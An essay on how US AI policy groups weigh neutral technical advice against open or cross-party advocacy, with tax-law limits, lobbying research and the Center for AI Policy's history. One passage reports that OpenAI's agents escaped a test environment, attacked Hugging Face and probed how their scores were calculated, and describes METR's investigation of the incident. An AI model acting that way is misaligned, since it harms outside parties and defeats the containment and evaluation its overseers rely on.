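# Technocratic Neutrality or Open Advocacy: How AI Policy Groups Choose Between Advising and Taking Sides

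## What AI policy groups are choosing between

AI policy groups are organisations outside government that try to shape how governments regulate artificial intelligence. In the United States they range from university research centres to lobbying organisations and election committees. Some supply technical analysis to officials of any party and endorse nothing, while others campaign for particular laws or spend money to elect or defeat politicians.

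Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill requiring developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A group with a few machine-learning experts on staff could brief legislators of both parties on what the bill would do and point out drafting errors, without taking a position. It could instead endorse or oppose the bill and lobby for votes. If the sponsor is running for another office, it could also pay for advertisements against the sponsor.

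That last option is realistic. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026 and lost. Much of the money around that race came through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. *AI Factions*, a guide to the groups involved kept by Kate Gage, director of the Higher Ground Institute, counted $21.3 million spent for Bores by committees that favour AI safety rules and $8.2 million spent against him by an affiliate of the industry network Leading the Future.

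### Positions, parties and disclosure

People arguing about whether AI policy groups should "stay neutral" tend to treat three questions as one: whether a group takes positions on policy, whether it favours a party, and whether it tells people what it is trying to achieve. A group's answer to one doesn't determine its answers to the others. Much of the confusion comes from the word "nonpartisan", which means only that a group doesn't favour a party.

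The most reserved groups decline to take policy positions. The *Funding Policy* of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, commits it to supplying data and analysis without advocating policies or lobbying. RAND, a research organisation that grew out of a 1946 project for the US Army Air Forces, also declines to advocate specific policies or political outcomes, and says this allows leaders to trust its work. Both follow technocratic neutrality, which means offering technical analysis to officials of any party while endorsing no candidate and few or no bills. The political scientist Roger Pielke uses the term "honest broker" for an adviser who goes further and widens or clarifies the options, but leaves the choice to the decision-maker. A group can be neutral without doing this. For example, if a client asks RAND about one option,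 a careful study of that option would be neutral but wouldn't widen the client's choices.

"Few or no bills" also leaves room for policy recommendations, and even CSET's publications may include researchers' views on which actions would serve security interests. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) goes further. *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* introduces IAPS as a nonpartisan think tank and, on the same page, promotes memos on what the US government should do about gaps in its controls on advanced chips. Open advocacy means publicly urging particular laws or decisions, whether or not the advocate favours a party. Read strictly, that definition already covers IAPS's memos, though a looser reading would treat them as the routine work of most Washington think tanks.

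A group can be wholly nonpartisan and still advocate openly. The clearest case is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which calls itself a "nonpartisan advocacy organization" and exists to advance public policies on AI and national security. Its *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announces support for a science initiative under two senators, the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. This is cross-party advocacy, which means advocating openly while seeking allies and supporting politicians in both parties. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group, also took this approach. The alternative is partisan alignment, which means working mainly for or through one party or political camp. This need not involve elections. A party-aligned think tank, for example, is a research organisation that mainly supplies one party with analysis and proposals.

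The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours AI regulation, blurs the boundary because it leans heavily towards the Democrats without quite belonging to their side. Its *Who we are* page describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives, and cites polling to show that concern about AI crosses party lines. Its leaders are progressive organisers, and one of them, Shaunna Thomas, spoke at the launch of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector" (quoted in Blavity). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the post-election edition of the same guide, places the Alliance in a camp that wants to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI-industry money. Yet one of the five candidates the Alliance opposed in the general election was a Democrat.

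A group also does not fully control how partisan it looks. Voters and politicians can come to see a position as belonging to one party, a process called party coding, even when the group holding it has said the same thing for years. Preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, had not become party-coded by July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A group that treats the two parties identically may also get a different reception from each because of asymmetric polarization, in which one party has moved further than the other or treats experts and compromise differently.

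Disclosure is a separate matter. Pielke's term "stealth advocacy" means promoting a policy while claiming only to report the facts. A group would be doing this if it privately wanted the frontier bill to pass and published a "neutral" briefing containing only the evidence in the bill's favour. Election advertisements, by contrast, can make clear which candidate they favour but not why the sponsor cares. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in Texas ran advertisements that never mentioned AI, supporting candidates of both parties but mostly Republicans.

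Groups that are open about their aims are not always open about their funding. CSET publishes its donors in bands, with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the top and Microsoft and Nvidia further down. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations. Public First Action has the most visible policy agenda of the three and campaigns openly for AI safeguards, but it had not disclosed its donors when Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for passing money to super PACs.

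### What US law allows

The legal categories do not neatly match these choices. Tax law has separate rules for lobbying, which concerns legislation, and political activity, which concerns candidates, according to *Political and lobbying activities* from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. An organisation's freedom to do either depends mostly on which paragraph of the tax code exempts it from tax.

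Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must not take sides in elections. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* forbids any direct or indirect support for, or opposition to, a candidate for public office. A charity may still hold candidate forums and publish voter guides if it does so without bias. But according to Justin Chung, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service who collects the IRS's examples in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), a guide can show bias just by covering only the issues that matter to the charity. A scorecard of candidates' views on frontier AI would be risky for that reason alone.

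This ban, the Johnson Amendment of 1954, is being challenged in court. The IRS had agreed with a group of Christian ministries not to enforce it against churches that endorse candidates, but a federal judge rejected the agreement, according to The Christian Post's *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026). In September 2026 the Justice Department asked an appeals court to overturn that decision. Its argument, according to The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates*, is based on the autonomy of churches, so it would not help a charity that works on AI.

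A charity may, however, do some lobbying. Under the IRS definition, a group is lobbying when it contacts legislators, or urges the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. The definition doesn't cover decisions by executive agencies, so a charity can press the Commerce Department for tighter chip export rules without using any of its lobbying allowance. Chung adds that nonpartisan analysis and testimony at a legislature's official request generally don't count either. A balanced briefing for both parties on the frontier bill therefore wouldn't count against the charity's allowance, but asking the same legislators to vote for the bill would.

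How much a charity may lobby depends on which test applies. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities. There is no fixed threshold, but courts have accepted shares of spending between 5% and 20%. A charity can instead choose a numerical test, and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limits: 20% of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year on its exempt purposes could spend $400,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to appeals to the general public. Chung cites an estimate from 2012 that fewer than 2% of eligible charities choose this test, even though it is generous to small organisations. Private foundations may not choose it, and generally pay a 20% tax on anything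 they spend on lobbying.

The law lets a charity take sides on policy and lobby within limits, so CSET and RAND go well beyond what tax law requires of a charity when they abstain from advocacy. A charity that calls itself nonpartisan is partly describing a legal duty, so the word is poor evidence that it has no view on a bill. The law is harder to apply when the bill's sponsor is also a candidate. Chung lists features that can turn a statement about an issue into campaigning, including naming a candidate, speaking close to an election, and choosing an issue that divides the candidates. Praise for the sponsor's bill a week before the primary could easily have all three. The same praise before a scheduled vote on the bill, with no election near, would be much safer.

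A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has far more freedom than a charity. According to the IRS, it may lobby as its primary activity, and it may take part in election campaigns as long as they are not its primary activity. Donors cannot deduct gifts that pay for the lobbying, and the public generally cannot learn who the donors are. A charity that loses its status by lobbying too much cannot later become a 501(c)(4).

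Super PACs exist to influence elections. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*, they may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. They may not contribute to federal candidates, whether in cash, in kind or through coordinated advertising. Political Law Briefing (2026) adds that individual donors must be US citizens or green card holders. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the filing may show only that organisation's name, which Transformer complained about.

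One network can combine all of these. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on lobbying by charities and explained that a group could lobby heavily as a 501(c)(4) and set up a separate charity to receive deductible gifts for its other work. The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a 501(c)(3), and its Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) can also fund a super PAC to campaign in elections. A charity cannot pay for campaigning, and if it gives money to a body that lobbies, the IRS may count the gift as the charity's own lobbying. The charity's officers may campaign in their private capacity, without its support.

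Public First has built the electoral part of such a network. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its 501(c)(4), Public First Action. It funds a nonpartisan super PAC called Public First, a Democratic one called Jobs and Democracy and a Republican one called Defending Our Values. In a single quarter of 2026, the nonpartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million and gave $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), while Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more. On the industry side, Leading the Future has much the same structure, with Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans and a linked 501(c)(4), Build American AI.

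### Where some of the groups stand

The table's descriptions come from the groups themselves, so they are better evidence of how each group wants officials and donors to see it than of how it behaves.

| Group | Legal form | How it describes itself | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Centre within Georgetown University | Provides data and analysis; does not advocate policies or lobby | Technocratic neutrality |
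| RAND | Nonprofit research organisation | Advocates no specific policies or political outcomes | Technocratic neutrality |
| IAPS | Project under a 501(c)(3), Rethink Priorities | Nonpartisan think tank offering "practical policy solutions" | Between neutrality and open advocacy |
| Center for AI Safety | 501(c)(3) | Reduces "societal-scale risks" from AI | Charity paired with an open advocate |
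| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Nonpartisan advocacy organisation | Cross-party advocacy |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) that funds super PACs | Educates the public and advances AI safeguards, as Transformer quotes its website | Cross-party advocacy, including elections |
| Guardrails Alliance | Super PAC | Supports candidates "at every level" who will pass AI safety rules | Open advocacy, close to partisan alignment |

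Encode AI is also an open advocate. It presses for child-safety mandates on technology companies, and Gage's September tally of election money lists it at about $120,000.

### From briefings to election spending

Three years earlier, almost none of this electoral machinery existed. That October, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded research groups had appeared within months, most with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had made AI catastrophe one of its priorities. IAPS had just begun to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation was recruiting with its co-founder's own money and aimed to become a major player in AI policy. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had met two dozen lawmakers, and the Center for AI Safety had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist. In 2025 the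 fight moved to preemption, first in Congress and then through a December executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Election money followed, and by April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance entered in June, and *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (The Next Web, 2026) presented it as a far smaller counterweight. By the end of that month, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, as reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). Three days after the November elections, in which both sides had winners and losers, Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, including $44.4 million by committees that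 favour regulation.

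## The case for staying a trusted nonpartisan adviser

People who defend technocratic neutrality argue that officials act on advice from people they trust, and that officials of both parties are more likely to trust an adviser who gains nothing when either side wins. On a subject as technical as AI, they think an adviser can achieve more through this trust than through an endorsement. They rarely argue that experts should keep out of politics.

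### Pielke's four roles for experts

Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarises the four roles from his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist does research without engaging in policy, though Pielke doubts that anyone quite manages this. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, as expert advisory committees do. An issue advocate tries to narrow the decision-maker's options, often to one. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website such as Expedia, which lists the available trips and leaves you to pick one. He warns his students only against stealth advocacy.

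The right role for an expert depends on how much people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. Pielke (2007) illustrates this in the chapter *Values* with a thought experiment about tornadoes and abortion. When a tornado approaches, everyone in its path wants to survive, so a reliable forecast nearly settles what to do. People who disagree about abortion mostly disagree about values, so better data won't bring them together. According to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science, Pielke thinks scientists have to choose between issue advocacy and honest brokering when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high.

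Facts alone can't settle much of AI policy, including whether the government should license frontier developers. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and people disagree about how much economic growth they would give up to make one less likely. But legislators who disagree about licensing may all want to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, or whether a bill's definition of a frontier developer would accidentally cover universities. A neutral adviser is most useful on questions like these.

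Pielke considers advocates essential to a healthy democracy and wants people in all four roles. He especially defends arbiters and honest brokers because contested issues already attract plenty of advocates, while authoritative advisory bodies sometimes drift into advocacy and risk their legitimacy. He concedes that a debate may not need an honest broker if advocacy groups together already cover the available options.

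### How a reliable adviser gains influence

Members of Congress vote on far more than they can study. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, began his research on congressional voting by reading bills and asking himself how he would vote. He told Grossmann in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that he couldn't make sense of about three quarters of them.

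An adviser who can explain a bill saves a legislator work, and Hall and Deardorff (2006) built a theory of lobbying on that saving in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists make it easier for legislators to do what they already want to do.

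In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator's office has a fixed amount of time and expertise, so more progress on one issue means less on others. An office with 100 hours might give 10 of them to AI. If a group hands over research that saves 20 hours, the office may divide those hours in the same proportions as before, and AI gets only two of them. If the group instead offers an hour of its own expert's time for every hour the office spends on AI, the office's 10 hours achieve what 20 would have before. The legislator then has a reason to spend more time on AI, because each hour goes further. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works like this second offer, which resembles a matching grant. A lobbyist might suggest an amendment, for example, and a staff member then has to put other work aside to draft it and find votes.

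A policy group can gain access to legislators without campaign money. Hall and Deardorff point out that legislators' offices regularly seek help from groups such as the Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, even though few such groups have a political action committee and many lack a large membership. They offer research that the offices find credible. An AI policy group with a few machine-learning experts and no voter base could gain access in the same way.

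Trust builds because the same people deal with each other repeatedly. A staff member who has used five accurate briefings from a group will probably spend less time checking the sixth, which makes the group more useful. If the sixth leaves out the main evidence against a bill, and an opponent points this out in a hearing, the staff member has a good reason not to call again. "Lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill", Hall and Deardorff write, and a reputation for milder deception can also reduce access. They cite a book on interest groups for this, not an experiment on source credibility. Accuracy doesn't guarantee an adviser's survival, though. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment.

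There is some direct evidence that briefings work. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, spent the 2015 session of a southern state legislature as an unpaid intern for its veterans' caucus. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills, which he picked at random from a list of 16. Each briefing was a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. Zelizer told Grossmann that he had to brief about 20 legislators to gain one cosponsor. He returned the next year to see whether the information spread between legislators who shared an office, and estimated that a briefing affected an office mate about 60% as much as the legislator he briefed.

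The effect is real but modest, and the conditions were favourable. Veterans' bills attract little opposition, and Zelizer expects much less spread on contested issues that legislators already know about. He was also working for a caucus of their colleagues, a warmer introduction than most outside groups can expect.

Hall and Deardorff's theory supports reliable advisers more clearly than neutral ones. It predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, avoid opponents, and seldom lobby undecided legislators, who may waste their help. Under the theory, legislators also trust and rely most on groups that share their goals, and they can usually work out a group's goals from its past testimony and publications. By this logic, a group that wants frontier AI rules and divides its time equally between supporters and opponents is wasting much of that time.

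The theory allows for some persuasion. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They think these conditions seldom occur together. The conditions may be more common in AI policy, where many legislators haven't yet needed to form a firm view.

Fong's research gives a better reason to talk to both parties. He looked at members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session, and so gained expertise while little else changed. Colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills then voted with them about four more times per session on that committee's subjects, a sizeable shift given that these pairs already agreed 73% of the time. Fong studied advice between members, not from outside groups. But if members pass on what they learn to people they already work with, an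 adviser whom committee members of both parties trust can reach many offices that a partisan adviser can't.

### Passing laws while few people are watching

Neutrality may also help by keeping an issue out of public view. *The rise and importance of Secret Congress*, a 2021 essay in the US politics newsletter Slow Boring, argued that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention to them. When voters follow a bill closely, its passage counts as a win for the president, and members of the other party who help pass it risk angering their own primary voters. Members are free to bargain over a bill few voters have heard of, because supporting it concedes nothing to the other party. For example, Congress put $35 billion into clean-energy research in late 2020, partly because nobody had labelled the legislation a climate bill.

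The essay therefore advises groups to present a bill as common sense rather than as a victory for one party, seek sponsors across the political spectrum, and educate staff, unless their allies have enough votes to pass it alone. Slow Boring calls this kind of help a "legislative subsidy." It notes that funders often push groups to do the opposite, because a noisy campaign is easier to show them than a series of meetings.

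In *Non-Party Government*, the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee tested how far lawmaking depends on both parties by examining votes on the laws that Congress enacted between 1973 and 2016. On landmark laws, an average of 66% of the House minority voted in favour, with little sign of decline as the parties drew apart. But the majority could have passed about 60% of landmark laws in the House, and about two thirds in the Senate, with only its own members' votes.

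Majority parties have a poor record of getting what they want without help. They achieved nothing on 49% of the 254 priorities that Curry and Lee identified for the years 1985 to 2016. According to a University of Maryland news release, 10 of the 254 were clear successes without support from the minority party's members and top leaders. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) extended the data to 2024 and looked only at the 152 priorities that became law. Of those, 14% passed without significant minority support, while 78% had the support of a majority of the minority party in at least one chamber.

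These results support the claim that an AI bill will probably need backers in both parties. They give much less support to the claim that it needs to be obscure, since many landmark laws were well known when they passed. A New York Times list reproduced on a Claremont McKenna College blog includes recent bipartisan laws on infrastructure, gun violence, same-sex marriage and a forced sale of TikTok. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium on state AI laws was also public knowledge. But Curry and Lee's data on enacted laws can't show how many quiet bills would have failed if they had been publicized, so the Secret Congress theory may still be right about some of them.

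The obvious exception to the bipartisan pattern is 2025. Republicans put most of their domestic agenda into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and passed it without Democratic votes. They achieved far more than in 2017, despite having a smaller House majority. *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy* (Lee 2026) attributes the difference mainly to President Trump's stronger hold on the party and to the decision to force a single vote on everything. Senate Republicans also voted unanimously on 429 of the 616 votes that split the parties in 2025, against a previous record of 160. Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026), however, attributes the unusual number of votes largely to nominations and budget amendments.

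Yet Congress kept passing laws that drew less attention. Wake Up To Politics (*One More Time*, 2025) counted 75 bills that Trump had signed or was about to sign, and doubted that any reader could name them all. Even the most partisan law of the period, the budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, left out AI preemption after the Senate removed the AI moratorium. A group that gives up on one party is betting that the other will win full control, stay united and care enough about AI to use that rare opportunity on it.

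### Neutrality in AI policy

Some people who work on AI safety want their colleagues to stop endorsing anything outside the issue. They worry that if a researcher warns that AI could kill everyone and then posts about housing or the Middle East, people who dislike those opinions may see the warning as part of the same politics. Outsiders may not distinguish one safety advocate from another, so one person's posts could hurt the whole movement. The usual example is climate change, which became partisan even though advocates appealed to people's concern for their children.

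This rule is weaker than technocratic neutrality because it leaves a group free to campaign for liability laws or limits on computing power. It is also harder to apply than it sounds. Critics think AI may lead to disaster by first giving a few people enormous power over everyone else. If they are right, a safety group that avoids discussing concentrated power because it sounds left-wing leaves out part of its own case.

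A different approach is to design proposals that serve goals governments already have. Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, recommends this in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* as a response to falling political interest. The UK called its 2023 meeting on AI the "AI Safety Summit", but at the follow-up in Paris in early 2025, US vice president JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone suggests using AI to speed up vaccine development, which would appeal to a government that wants innovation and also protect against engineered pathogens. Governments could also get better at monitoring AI progress, or prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure.

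Whittlestone insists that the benefits must be genuine. A safety group misleads the officials it advises if it presents a proposal as innovation policy without believing it would help innovation, and it will lose their trust if they notice. She also wants groups to draft stronger rules now, so they are ready when an accident or a startling new capability makes politicians more interested. She would combine both approaches with efforts to make officials and the public care more about AI risks.

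### METR as an outside investigator

Politicians who disagree about what to do after an AI accident still need to know what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

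Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave preliminary answers to seven agreed questions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated their scores. Earlier reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions. The investigation was what Pielke calls science arbitration, and people on any side of AI policy can use its findings. OpenAI would probably have been slower to open its files to a group that was also paying for advertisements against the company's political allies.

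METR accepted conditions in return. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the scope left out a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing another incident. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. The investigators could freely describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

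In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions, but said these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Disclosing this lets readers take it into account. Advisers to legislators face the same pressure, because being blunt could lose them the access that makes them useful, but they usually don't disclose it.

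### What neutral advisers may never ask for

Suppose a group's experts privately believe that governments should stop companies from training certain models. They brief legislators accurately on a frontier AI bill, fix its definitions and compare three versions of its reporting rules. The legislators come to trust them but never learn that the experts consider all three versions far from adequate. The group has protected its reputation without using it to argue for the policy it cares about most.

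Pielke's framework offers a partial answer, because an honest broker can add options that nobody had considered. The group could include a ban on training those models in its briefing and describe the likely consequences. However, the group would only be describing the ban, and a legislator may reasonably assume that an option nobody recommends isn't urgent.

An honest broker must also have "no stake or stated interest in the outcome", according to *Devaluing Science* in The New Atlantis, but many AI safety groups exist because their founders wanted a particular outcome. If such a group hides its preference and lets it influence which options it presents, it becomes a stealth advocate. Pielke thinks individuals find arbitration and honest brokering very difficult, and prefers to give both jobs to committees with recognised authority. A small group whose members broadly agree is a poor substitute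 for such a committee.

Technical bodies sometimes make demands. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log serious incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR could ask for this without straying far from its expertise. If it demanded a licensing law, it would find it harder to remain an investigator whom every side accepts.

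### Costly policies don't stay out of sight

Quiet advice works best on uncontroversial bills, though cost can still be an obstacle. One bill in Zelizer's experiment would have kept students in military training from running out of state scholarship money before they graduated. It was pro-military, pro-student and unlikely to offend anyone, but it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars, and it failed.

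Serious AI rules would cost some of the world's richest companies far more than that. Those companies can hire experts to help their own allies, and Hall and Deardorff warn that groups with more money for analysis and lobbying will have an advantage. They can also draw public attention to a bill that had received little. An industry network as well funded as Leading the Future can turn a technical dispute into an election issue whether or not safety groups want it to.

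Famous laws often pass with votes from both parties, so visibility alone need not defeat a bill. The greater danger may be how majorities win those votes. In Curry and Lee's data on successful party priorities, majorities most often (54% of the time) began with a strong partisan proposal and then gave up its most contentious parts. If the contentious part of an AI bill is the requirement that would actually restrain developers, a safety group could help pass a popular bipartisan law that no longer contains that requirement.

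## The case for campaigning openly with both parties

An adviser who takes no position can explain what a strict AI rule would do, but can't ask lawmakers to keep it in the bill. Lobbyists for the companies the rule would restrain are asking them to remove it. People who favour cross-party advocacy think somebody has to argue for the rule. They think it should be a group with allies in both parties, because the bill will probably need votes from both.

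Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), makes the most detailed version of this argument in his seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). The series appeared while CAIP was running out of money, and its first part was an appeal for donations, so he had an interest in persuading readers that donors undervalue advocacy.

### Research needs someone to promote it

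If a researcher finds a cheap way to make AI models more reliable, companies will want to use it. Green-Lowe thinks this is why good technical ideas mostly spread without help. Good laws don't, because the companies they would restrain will oppose them and most legislators will never hear of them. He describes the value of the AI safety movement's policy work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. Improving Q therefore achieves almost nothing when P is close to zero.

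Using public websites and LinkedIn profiles, Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks this ratio is backwards. Some researchers also brief officials, but even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate, the ratio would still be almost three to one. He shares his list only on request, because some groups on it prefer to look like mainstream think tanks, so readers can't easily check how he classified people.

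The formula supports part of his conclusion. Suppose Q grows in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates. Then 200 researchers and 60 advocates give a value of 12,000, while an even split of the same 260 people gives 16,900, about 40% more. But an even split gives the highest value under those assumptions, so the formula alone doesn't justify having more advocates than researchers.

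Green-Lowe argues for that with an analogy to building houses. A surveyor can make a crew of 1,000 builders more efficient, but if you and a friend are building a house together, neither of you should survey full time. The analogy works only if the builders already know what to build, and he thinks they do. His series lists "orphaned" policies that researchers have proposed but nobody has turned into detailed legislation or promoted. He also thinks almost any requirement for a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before a company releases a billion-dollar model would be better than the status quo. Someone who worries that Congress could pass a bad AI law and never repeal it should care more about Q, because more advocacy makes things worse if Q is negative.

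Advocacy was also short of money. A former CAIP research fellow estimated in 2025 that donors spent about $20 million a year on direct advocacy for AI safety, or roughly 2.5% of all AI safety spending, though the fellow thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Tax rules that discourage gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations explain some of the shortage.

Green-Lowe puts more blame on who works for the funders. He looked at the people who assess AI safety grants at five large funders and counted the equivalent of 19 with a research background and five with political advocacy experience. Only one person was clearly an experienced advocate, and he reached five by counting each borderline case as half a person and each person with minor experience as 15% of one. He suspects that researchers find research proposals easier to appreciate, and that funders assess grants too informally to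 notice the bias. He may be right, but funders with good reasons to prefer research would probably hire researchers too.

His complaint about money is now partly out of date. In the 2026 elections, super PACs that favour regulation spent more than twice the fellow's estimate for a year of advocacy. But that money went to election advertisements rather than to drafting bills or visiting congressional offices, so that work could still be short of people.

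### How advocates work with congressional staff

Green-Lowe uses illustrative numbers to show how a good report can go unread. A staff member who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If technology is one of those areas and includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if 25 AI proposals are circulating, each gets one hour. Interruptions may cut that to 20 or 30 minutes, which a recent political science graduate could easily spend working out the jargon.

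CAIP's lobbyists tried to meet most of the House and Senate staff responsible for AI about once a quarter, for half an hour each. They explained the risks, introduced technical experts and concerned constituents, and suggested edits to draft bills. They also endorsed bills publicly, because offices want to know who supports a proposal before spending time on it. Staff often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's policies, so CAIP kept in touch with companies, academics and copyright holders. It began organising student groups because offices also asked what part of the public it represented.

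Green-Lowe also advises groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a warning. Some safety advocates had welcomed executive action because they expected little from Congress, but no Republican had to endorse the order, and President Trump repealed it. Green-Lowe argues that bypassing one party's legislators makes it harder to win their votes later.

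He also advises groups to hire from both parties, ask a colleague from the relevant party to check their material, and, at work, stop comparing AI to global warming or COVID. He thinks most people need about four hours of training to do this. That seems optimistic, since whether an issue becomes associated with one party also depends on what politicians and opponents do. Insisting on sponsors from both parties also lets either party block a group's whole agenda by refusing to provide a sponsor.

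### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023, and most of the original team left soon after it hired its first professionals that winter. Green-Lowe joined to work on legislation and ended up running the organisation as well. CAIP openly urged Congress to pass "strong AI safety legislation", and in April 2024 it published a complete model bill.

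The bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small federal office would have checked the audits and blocked the release of any system whose audit was inadequate. Developers would have shared liability for catastrophes that their business partners or users helped to cause. The largest data centres would have had to verify their customers, partly so that the government would know who was accumulating advanced chips. Officials could have acted immediately against a system already causing catastrophic harm. Green-Lowe estimated that policies like these would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on regulators, hoping to make it more attractive to Republicans.

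Even CAIP didn't ask for everything it thought might help. When its lobbyists mentioned banning or pausing research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), staff stared blankly and the meeting soon ended. Proposing mandatory audits led to more meetings. Open advocates can feel the same pressure to ask for less that neutral advisers do. But unlike neutral advisers, Green-Lowe could say publicly that a global moratorium would probably work better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one.

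In just under two years, CAIP held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events. At one event, in February 2025, 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks to staff on Capitol Hill, and the Democratic congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, but none of the bills passed. CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. CAIP also endorsed two congressional candidates. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI chief executives a letter that echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire.

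These are mostly measures of activity, and they come from CAIP. Green-Lowe admits that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior employee. He gives more weight to repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and to invitations to propose additions to the annual defence and spending bills. He wouldn't name the three offices that accepted CAIP's edits, because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check what may have been CAIP's most useful work.

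Donors lost interest in CAIP while congressional offices were still meeting with it. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders turned CAIP down. By May it had about $150,000 in reserve and needed at least $133,000 a month, mostly for salaries. Its public appeal didn't raise enough, and it had ceased operations by the time Green-Lowe wrote the last part of his series in June.

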